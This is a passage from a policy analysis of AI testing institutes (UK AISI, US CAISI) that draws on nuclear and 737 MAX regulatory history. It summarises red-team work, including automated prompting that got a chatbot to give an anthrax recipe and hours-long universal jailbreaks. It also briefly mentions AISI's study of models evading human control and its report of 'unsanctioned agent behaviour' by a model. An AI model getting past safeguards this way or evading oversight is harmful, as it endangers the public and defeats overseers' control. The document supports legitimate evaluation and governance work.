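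The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes a more serious omission. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew of the test, and none told the agency. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

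In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in checking it, to assess Boeing's work independently. The FAA could have kept review of the whole system in-house in 2012, but its engineers would still have relied on Boeing to tell them when the design changed.

### The estimate that did not ground the fleet

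After the first crash, the FAA had enough information to see that the aircraft was dangerous. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for what to do if the tail moved when it should not. The order did not name MCAS. In an analysis dated 3 December, FAA engineers estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. According to the House committee, they assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would recover from a malfunction in time.

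The agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software because it believed that pilots who had been warned could handle the problem until then. This decision was less obviously reckless than it seems from the figure of 15 crashes. Spread evenly over 45 years, 15 crashes would average one every three years, which gives about a 13% chance of at least one in any five months. The chance in early 2019 should have been even lower, because airlines had received only a small part of the eventual fleet. The second crash came 97 days after the date of the analysis.

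Using the estimate this way had two problems. The 99% assumption had little support, since the Lion Air crew had faced a confusing set of alarms at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot regulate, later criticised the assumptions behind Boeing's safety assessment. Also, nobody had decided beforehand how many predicted deaths would ground an airliner, so officials had to weigh an uncertain risk against the immediate and visible disruption of grounding hundreds of aircraft.

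The FAA was slow to ground the MAX even after the second crash. China grounded it on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head said the agency's review had found no basis for a grounding. The FAA reversed itself on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two flights had failed in similar ways. It had in effect waited for evidence of a common cause, while other regulators treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft in less than five months as enough reason to act. The MAX did not return to service in the United States until late 2020.

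Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command, and can face penalties if they don't. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work on critical new features to that company. It also approves the individual employees who do delegated work and assigns them advisers, and the law forbids the employees' managers to interfere.

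The act left delegation in place. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's changes had given managers fewer chances to interfere, but that the company could still retaliate against these employees through pay and lay-off decisions. The FAA did act faster than in 2018 when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 on 5 January 2024, grounding similar aircraft the next day. That decision was easier because investigators could see the hole and airlines could inspect each aircraft for loose parts.

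### Which roles the evidence says to separate

The two nuclear cases are good evidence for separating promotion from regulation. In both, officials had a reason to keep safety problems quiet that was unrelated to the evidence, and at the AEC they did keep them quiet. Neither case supports taking technical evaluation away from regulators. The American and Japanese reformers thought that a regulator without its own experts would come to depend on the promoters or the industry, so they paid for in-house expertise.

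The FAA had no legal mandate to promote Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX, but much of the relevant knowledge was at Boeing, and the agency could not tell which of its questions had gone unanswered. Regulators learn about a company's products through close contact with it, so cutting contact would have made the problem worse. The 2020 law changed who approves the company's representatives and what the company must disclose. These changes are smaller than ending delegation and probably more useful.

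A separate weakness was that regulators had evidence of risk and the legal power to act, but did not act. NISA knew about the tsunami risk, the NRC knew about the Davis-Besse incident, and the FAA had its own prediction. Independence from promoters might have helped NISA, but it is hard to see how dividing roles further would have led the FAA to ground the MAX in December 2018. A rule set in advance for how much predicted risk requires a grounding might have done so.

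The safety record of US airlines also supports delegation. Between February 2009 and April 2018 no passenger died in an accident on a US airline, and the aircraft in service included many that company employees had helped to certify. A committee that the Department of Transportation appointed after the crashes concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that ending it would not make flying safer. The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, because accident rates also depend on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and many of the aircraft were certified long before the current programme began. Still, the record makes it hard to argue that company staff can never do a regulator's technical work.

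Advocates of splitting an agency tend to underestimate the drawbacks. The AEC's laboratories could go to only one of the new agencies, so Congress had to give the regulator a legal right of access to them. Specialists who move to the regulator lose daily contact with new designs, and those who stay no longer have to think like inspectors.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

When Congress split the AEC in 1974, it could divide the agency's experts between two agencies, because the AEC owned the laboratories and had designed many of the reactors. Frontier AI was developed mainly inside a few companies, and governments have had to recruit experts from them or from universities. A legislature that separated AI promotion from AI regulation in the same way might create a regulator with clear loyalties but very little knowledge of AI. The MAX is a closer comparison on this point, because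 Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners and the FAA could not easily have found experts on the aircraft elsewhere.

Having few firms also means having little data. Airlines fly millions of similar flights a year, so the FAA could estimate how often a fault would kill people, even though one of its assumptions was poor. AI has no comparable record of serious accidents, and the same model can behave differently with new tools or a new prompt. Aviation regulators also inherited a large body of settled requirements and test methods, while AI evaluators still face the evaluation gap. Requiring a developer to pass an approved set of tests could therefore give false comfort, even if the evaluator were fully independent.

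AI products change faster than aircraft, which makes late disclosure more likely. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012 and received approval five years later, and the FAA still missed a change to one piece of software. Suppose Northmoor gives evaluators ten days with Osprey, then adds a tool that lets the model run code and raises the limit on how long it can work alone. The model's weights would be the same, but the evaluators would have tested a different product. A duty to report such changes would matter more for AI than for aircraft, and officials would need enough technical staff to recognise which changes require new tests.

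## How government testing institutes work and why they lack regulatory power

Britain and the United States both have technical staff inside government, at AISI and CAISI respectively, but neither institute can compel a developer to do anything. Their role is to gather evidence. They test a frontier model only if its developer agrees, and neither can block its release, whatever the tests find.

### Where the institutes sit in government

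No statute created either institute. The British government announced AISI in a policy paper in November 2023 and placed it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department in July 2026. According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. AISI now belongs to a department that also wants civil servants to use more AI. This conflict of interest is much weaker than the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the Cabinet Office does not develop frontier models.

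CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and gave it a new mandate in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Under that mandate, CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and other threats.

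Another of CAISI's tasks is to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI therefore advocates for the same industry whose products it tests. The list of tasks hardly changed when the center was renamed in 2026. On NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, "SI" has replaced "AI".

Besides cyberattacks and weapons, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies whether models could evade human control, how they might influence people's views, and how society could adapt to them.

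### From agreement to test result

If Northmoor wanted CAISI to test Osprey, it would first sign an agreement. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover joint research and evaluations before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name those partners, but the institute's first agreements, in August 2024, were with OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

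Northmoor would then give the testers access to Osprey, often in a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If Osprey refuses to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure, testers can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the information or a filter blocked the answer. They can test the model's knowledge with the filter removed, then test the filter by attacking the complete product. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where specialists can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

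The AI Security Institute (AISI) works in a similar way, also under voluntary agreements. In its first year, it chose models that it expected to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. Its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that this method could miss other dangerous systems.

The same document sets out three tiers of testing, which AISI described as a work in progress. Automated tests come first and take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. If the results suggest a worrying jump in ability, AISI spends another one to two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks and reading individual transcripts. The most intensive tier adds full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies, and can take several weeks.

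The usual 10 to 14 days' notice before a commercial launch is only enough for the automated tier and perhaps part of the next. If Osprey did badly on the automated tests, the slower tests that could show how serious the problem was might not finish until after the model's public release. AISI also did not know how reliably the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones, so a good automated result might lead it to stop testing too early.

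Testers must also draw out abilities that a model does not show when asked a plain question. They may rewrite the prompt, train the model further on similar tasks, or give it software tools. AISI keeps the tasks it uses for this preparation separate from the tasks it scores, to avoid overestimating the model's abilities. AISI said it was still far from being able to claim that it finds the most a determined attacker could get from a model.

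The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026, describes the red team at work. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. On another occasion, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

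Besides giving results to the developer, AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, and its founding paper provides for sharing results with other governments where it can do so safely. Buckley (2024) explains in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* that AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and that it publishes only selected results, leaving out commercial secrets and sensitive security information. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. CAISI has also published assessments, but it had stopped by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

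Northmoor could respond to a bad result by strengthening Osprey's filter, delaying the launch or doing nothing, and the institute would have no say in the choice. Northmoor could also mention the tests in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

### Money, staff and credited findings

The two institutes have similar legal positions but very different resources.

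| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million (2026) | $10 million for fiscal 2026, or about $15 million including a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists (October 2026) | Less than a third of AISI's staff (July 2026) |
| Testing completed | More than 30 models (November 2025) | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) |
| Vulnerabilities credited in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable | Several (July 2026) | None (July 2026) |

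Published comparisons of the budgets disagree because they count different things. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's in July 2026. It counted $15 million for CAISI, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times article, which is almost six times CAISI's funding with the loan and nearly nine times without it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also gives the $10 million figure and reports that CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years.

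The New York Times article compared a single year of CAISI's funding, $10 million, with £360 million of government money for AISI, which is more than five years of funding at AISI's current rate. The resulting ratio of 48 therefore overstates the difference in annual funding. That difference may still grow. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, but does not say how many years the money covers.

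The testing totals cannot show which institute does more testing, because AISI's figure counts models and CAISI's counts evaluations. CAISI may evaluate the same model both before and after release. A minister gave AISI's figure in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), and CAISI's count came six months later.

The system cards come closer to measuring results. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none from CAISI. This is decent evidence that developers learn about their own products from AISI's testing, but weaker evidence that CAISI finds little, because developers choose what to put in a system card and cannot freely print classified findings. An institute that concentrates on measuring models' abilities will also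 report fewer weaknesses in safeguards than one with a large red team.

### Testing the case for a body without powers

Supporters of the non-regulatory design often argue that a company may tell more to a tester that cannot punish it. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that sharing information needs a "trusted actor", and that AISI could pass warnings between firms whose competition lawyers would stop them from talking directly. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also credits trusted relationships for its access to models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

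The institutes have obtained a lot without legal powers. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and developers frequently give CAISI models without their normal safeguards. This shows that firms will share with a body that cannot punish them, but not that they share more because it cannot. Showing that would require comparing what the same companies give AISI with what they give a regulator, such as the EU's AI Office. Companies also have other reasons to cooperate. They get free work from scarce experts, and they may hope that cooperating will make legislation seem unnecessary. If that hope is important, the voluntary system depends partly on the threat of regulation.

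The claim that this design avoids the need for a new law has much better support. AISI was testing models before release within about a year of its announcement, but Britain's promised general AI bill had still not appeared in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. If AISI had waited for a statute, it would have missed almost three years of models. The drawback is that ministers can change such a body as easily as they set it up. Burnham moved AISI to another department without an act of Parliament, and Lutnick rewrote CAISI's purpose in a press release.

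There is also good evidence that testing methods are immature. AISI called the science "too nascent" for outside tests to certify that a system is safe, an admission made somewhat more credible by AISI's interest in making its own work sound reliable. The methods also have to keep changing as models improve. In December 2025, AISI reported that its red team took several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, up from minutes several generations of models earlier (Computer Weekly, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). A law requiring developers to withstand a one-hour attack might have looked strict at the start of that period and lenient by the end.

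Immature testing methods are a reason to keep particular tests and pass marks out of a statute, but not to withhold a right of access. Parliament could require Northmoor to give AISI the unfiltered version of Osprey 30 days before release and leave the choice of tests to AISI's scientists. If anything, uncertain methods make access more valuable, because testers need more time and more versions of the model to reach a reliable conclusion.

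The argument about hiring and speed is mostly assertion. AISI compares itself to a start-up inside government and has recruited from leading AI companies, including a research director from Google DeepMind. CAISI has no regulatory powers either, yet it is small and has trouble recruiting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. Pay explains this difference better than legal status does. Transformer even suggests that putting CAISI into law would give it the stability to attract more talent. A government could also pay a regulator's engineers competitive salaries.

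Another argument is that by refusing to certify any model, AISI leaves the decision and the blame with the company. If AISI certified Osprey as safe and Osprey then helped someone attack a hospital, Northmoor could point to the certificate. The 737 MAX showed that a government approval can rest on a company's incomplete account of its own product. In practice, however, a test can reassure people even without a certificate. Northmoor could truthfully announce that AISI had tested Osprey before launch, and many customers would take this as approval. A regulator could also have powers to obtain information and stop dangerous releases without ever certifying a model as safe.

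CAISI lacks regulatory power largely because of the tradition at NIST, which houses it. NIST has developed measurements and voluntary standards since 1901, when Congress founded it as the National Bureau of Standards, and it does not regulate. A testing centre placed inside NIST was always likely to follow that pattern, but this doesn't show that the design suits frontier AI. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, State or War, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The history of nuclear regulation supports their concern, but moving CAISI to the Department of Energy could create a similar conflict, because that department now promotes nuclear power and holds supercomputing agreements with AI companies.

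The evidence supports starting with a testing body that has no regulatory powers when a government has no AI law and little expertise. It gives much weaker support for keeping the body without powers once it has trained staff and three years of results.

### Losing access in September 2026

The main weakness of voluntary access is that a company can withhold a model, as Anthropic did on 1 September 2026 when it launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. AISI had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access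 to every company's models.

The problem spread three weeks later, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was formally for a delay, but if the delay lasts past a model's launch, AISI can't test the model before deployment.

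The White House restored the UK's access to new AI models in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government had worked with AI companies and the US government to "retain access", and that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about the access that day, he suggested it might not last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

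This episode weakens the argument from trust. AISI had no power to punish anyone and had good relations with both companies, yet it lost access because a foreign government requested it. A legal right to access might not have solved the problem. If British law had required OpenAI to hand over GPT-6 Sol before launch, the company would have had to choose between that law and its own government's wishes. It might have complied with the law, but it might also have delayed the British release.

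Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. She blames regulatory friction. Britain had no general AI law, so its 7% must come from other rules or from business decisions. The difference between the British and EU figures is at best a rough guide to how many more releases a new law would delay or block.

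### Findings that nobody has to act on

Even with full access, an institute can only advise. According to the New York Times article, AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested by May 2026. Companies repaired some of these gaps, and the longer time needed for a universal jailbreak suggests that safeguards improved. AISI's feedback probably contributed, though developers also had their own staff and reasons to improve them. But the December 2025 findings showed that AISI could still get past the protections of every system it tested. Nobody outside the companies had the job of deciding whether the remaining weaknesses were acceptable.

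Even the US government can disregard its own testers' findings. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before a federal order took them offline in June 2026, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the outcome. Neither officials nor the companies were legally required to consider them. In Transformer's assessment, the UK's AISI had more influence within its own government because it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre and its leaders had close links to the prime minister's office. Those advantages are personal and political, so a new prime minister could end them.

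### Depending on the developers' goodwill

The public record contains no clear case of AISI softening a finding to protect its access to a company's next model, and there is some evidence that it doesn't do this. Around the time Mythos 5.1 launched, AISI published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the earlier Mythos 5, which Anthropic probably did not welcome. Anthropic said it withheld the newer model because it was limited to American organisations, which is consistent with what the White House later asked of both companies.

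AISI chooses which results to publish and keeps its methods confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it left out a finding for security reasons or to keep a company friendly. Its staff may not always be able to tell either, since the decision could be as small as how to word a summary or when to release a report. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure to keep companies friendly, because AISI would see the next model whatever it wrote about the last one.

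### Attempts to put the institutes into law

AISI still had no statutory basis at the end of November 2026, although several people had tried to give it one. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as energy and healthcare. The amendments concerned statutory powers for AISI, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* connects them to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. One amendment in the list published by the UK Parliament would add AISI alongside the Information Commission, Britain's data protection regulator, in a clause on the duties of digital service providers.

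When Narayan announced his plans on 12 October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that they contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Within two weeks the government proposed a clause of its own as an amendment to the bill. Smith says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall under the law if, for example, an energy company used its model. AISI would be the obvious body to carry out the tests, but the government would hold the legal power.

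The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as going through Parliament.

CAISI's supporters in Congress want to give it a legal basis without making it a regulator. The House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to do this, H.R. 9363, on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and let it plan further ahead, but developers could still refuse its requests and ignore its findings.

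In November 2026 the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. Under the committee's proposal, as described in the Society for Computers & Law's article *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the requirements. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training and block a release.

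This plan separates measuring a risk from deciding what to do about it, and it would let AISI keep whatever trust it gains from having no power to punish. Britain would also have to find technical staff for a second body, since a regulator that could not understand AISI's evidence would have to rely on either AISI's judgment or the developer's. AISI would be giving evidence to ministers who might not want to hear it and who could cut its budget or move it to another department again.

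## Political control over government testing institutes

During 2026, CAISI went through two directors, an announcement disappeared from its website, and it stopped publishing some of its findings. The government needed no new law for any of this. Politicians can interfere with CAISI even though it has no power to regulate companies. Much of the information about these events comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and their accounts need to be kept separate from what departments and named people said on the record.

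### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said his time at Anthropic worried officials. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

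The department gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, where an official told Mitchell (2026) that it had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's unnamed sources said that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose someone else. A spokesman said the new director would be Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The replacement is therefore on record, but the White House's role and the motive are not. The anonymous account is still fairly credible, since the department gave no other reason for dropping someone it had just chosen.

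Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed to Mitchell, in *SCOOP* (2026), that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that the department did not say why Fall had left and promised a permanent director within weeks. CAISI still had none on 8 November. Representative Ro Khanna's letter to the commerce secretary (Khanna, 2026) refers to press reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. But the letter also says that Fall resigned, and Mitchell's two sources described a resignation.

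### What CAISI stopped publishing

In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said White House officials ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI.

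President Trump signed that order on 2 June, directing the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. About a week later, the Journal, again citing unnamed people, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but did not address the instruction in her published reply.

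The halt was partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. Khanna's letter cites another assessment from July, in which CAISI and AISI jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, also a Chinese model. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which may be true of the months after July but not of July itself. Khanna complained more narrowly that CAISI no longer reported whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study this and publish "as appropriate".

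Both July reports covered foreign models, so the public learned little from them about American ones. In one case, the information came from the company itself. After the government restricted Anthropic's new models over their hacking abilities, the company announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell reported. CAISI may well have agreed, but because it cannot freely publish its own assessment, it would struggle to correct the company's summary if it were wrong.

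Members of both parties objected. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked for specific reasons for the departures, the missing agreements and the blocked reports. He set a deadline of 1 September, but a member of the minority party cannot compel an answer by letter.

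### The reporting line to the White House

CAISI's new name probably means less than the other changes, because other agencies changed their wording too. On 29 September Trump ordered the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Two weeks later, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a story by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns left. Then Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former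 government officials who said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions.

The October story describes a transfer of three people, while the November story describes an informal arrangement, so it is unclear exactly what changed. An informal arrangement is also hard to check. If a White House official asks CAISI to reword a finding, Congress may never learn of the request, and there may be no written rule against it.

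Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The June halt is some evidence of muting, but there is no comparable public evidence that anyone has altered a result. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also worried that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter to be settled in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

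Political pressure could also work against a company. If officials did remove Burns because of their quarrel with Anthropic, they might welcome a harsh finding about an Anthropic model and a mild one about a competitor's. The White House was divided over model testing. Cairncross wanted it to give more weight to security, while David Sacks, an investor who advised the president on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models.

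Others expect the new arrangement to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decisions about AI. Transformer's reporting on the June order against Anthropic's models partly supports this, because CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence while people with access to the president argued over what to do. But if Kratsios and Cairncross had been co-managing CAISI since April, their involvement did not prevent that. CAISI's yearly allocation was still $10 million in November. The hope of more influence is reasonable, but so far there is less evidence for it than for the fear of muted findings.

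### A founding statute

CAISI lacks formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. H.R. 9363 would provide it. The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI's duties into law, so a commerce secretary could no longer change them by press release. Closing the center would require an act of Congress, at least until the law expired after five years.

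Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, argues that it is unhealthy for every new administration to create its own agency. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in January 2026 Kratsios also supported a statute but wanted CAISI to concentrate on technical standards. People who agree that CAISI should be permanent may therefore disagree about how much testing it should do.

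The draft would also give the director the right to join any interagency discussion of AI policy that the president's office convenes, and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June, this could have put CAISI's test results in front of the people making the decision, though they could still have ignored them. It is also a better way to connect CAISI to the White House than an informal reporting line, because the testers could speak to the president's staff without taking orders from them.

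A statute like this would not have protected Burns, kept Fall in his job or prevented the halt on publication. The draft lets the commerce secretary appoint the director and has no provision on dismissal. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer gives CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. If Northmoor told CAISI about a flaw in Osprey, California could not use that disclosure against the company. This should make developers more open with CAISI, but it would also prevent officials with regulatory power from acting on useful evidence.

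The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June, after adopting a substitute text that it describes as making conforming and technical changes. The House had not voted on the bill by 17 September, when Obernolte said it could become part of a larger package and reach the floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form their work on AI will take.

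### Protecting the director and the findings

A fixed term would help only if the law also said when the government could end it early. If CAISI's director had a five-year term and the commerce secretary could dismiss them only for misconduct or incapacity, the White House would have found it harder to remove Burns once he held the post, because having worked at Anthropic is neither. The White House could still have stopped him from taking the post, and according to Mitchell's unnamed sources he had not finished joining CAISI. A fixed term also can't stop a director from resigning, as Fall did, or make a secretary fill the vacancy. Japan's nuclear regulator has stronger protection, because dismissing a commissioner requires the consent of both houses of parliament. The United States might struggle to copy this, since the Supreme Court has struck down some limits on the president's power to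 dismiss agency heads.

A duty to publish would have dealt most directly with what happened in June. Under the draft bill, the director "may" release an evaluation but does not have to, and a director whom the secretary can dismiss is unlikely to do so against the White House's wishes. The bill also forbids CAISI to publish anything a developer has given it unless the developer consents. It does not specify whether this covers the results of CAISI's own tests on a model the developer supplied. If it does, Northmoor could block an unfavorable report on Osprey.

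Some findings should stay secret, such as a working method for attacking a hospital's network, so any duty to publish would need a security exception. Officials could stretch that exception, particularly now that the June order has classified the testing of hacking abilities. Congress could limit the abuse by requiring CAISI to publish a summary by a set date and send the full report to the relevant committees. Under that rule, Cairncross could still have kept details from the public, but members of Congress would have known what he was withholding. Of the protections missing from the bill, this one would probably do the most good for the least money.

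### Budget, board and home department

A protected budget would guard against a director softening a report because next year's money depends on the people it would embarrass. It would not have prevented any of the events of 2026, since none of them depended on a budget cut. The bill would do little to protect the budget, because it only authorises $20 million a year, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

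The $20 million figure reflects House rules, which bar a new bill from authorising more than a limit set by the Appropriations Committee, Transformer reports. The wider draft law that Obernolte released earlier in June had proposed $100 million. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, told colleagues that he supported a higher amount, according to Roll Call. The draft also lets the secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the usual pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.

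A scientific board would help against a different danger, that someone changes a result without outsiders noticing. If outside scientists approved CAISI's methods in advance and saw the results before publication, an official who wanted to turn a failed test into a pass would have to persuade them or hope they kept quiet. But a board cannot protect a director from dismissal, and it may not be able to protect its own members. Trump reportedly dismissed the whole National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, the day after Burns left. A statute requires that board to exist, according to AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026). A law that creates a board but lets the president dismiss its members at will gives them little more security than CAISI's director has.

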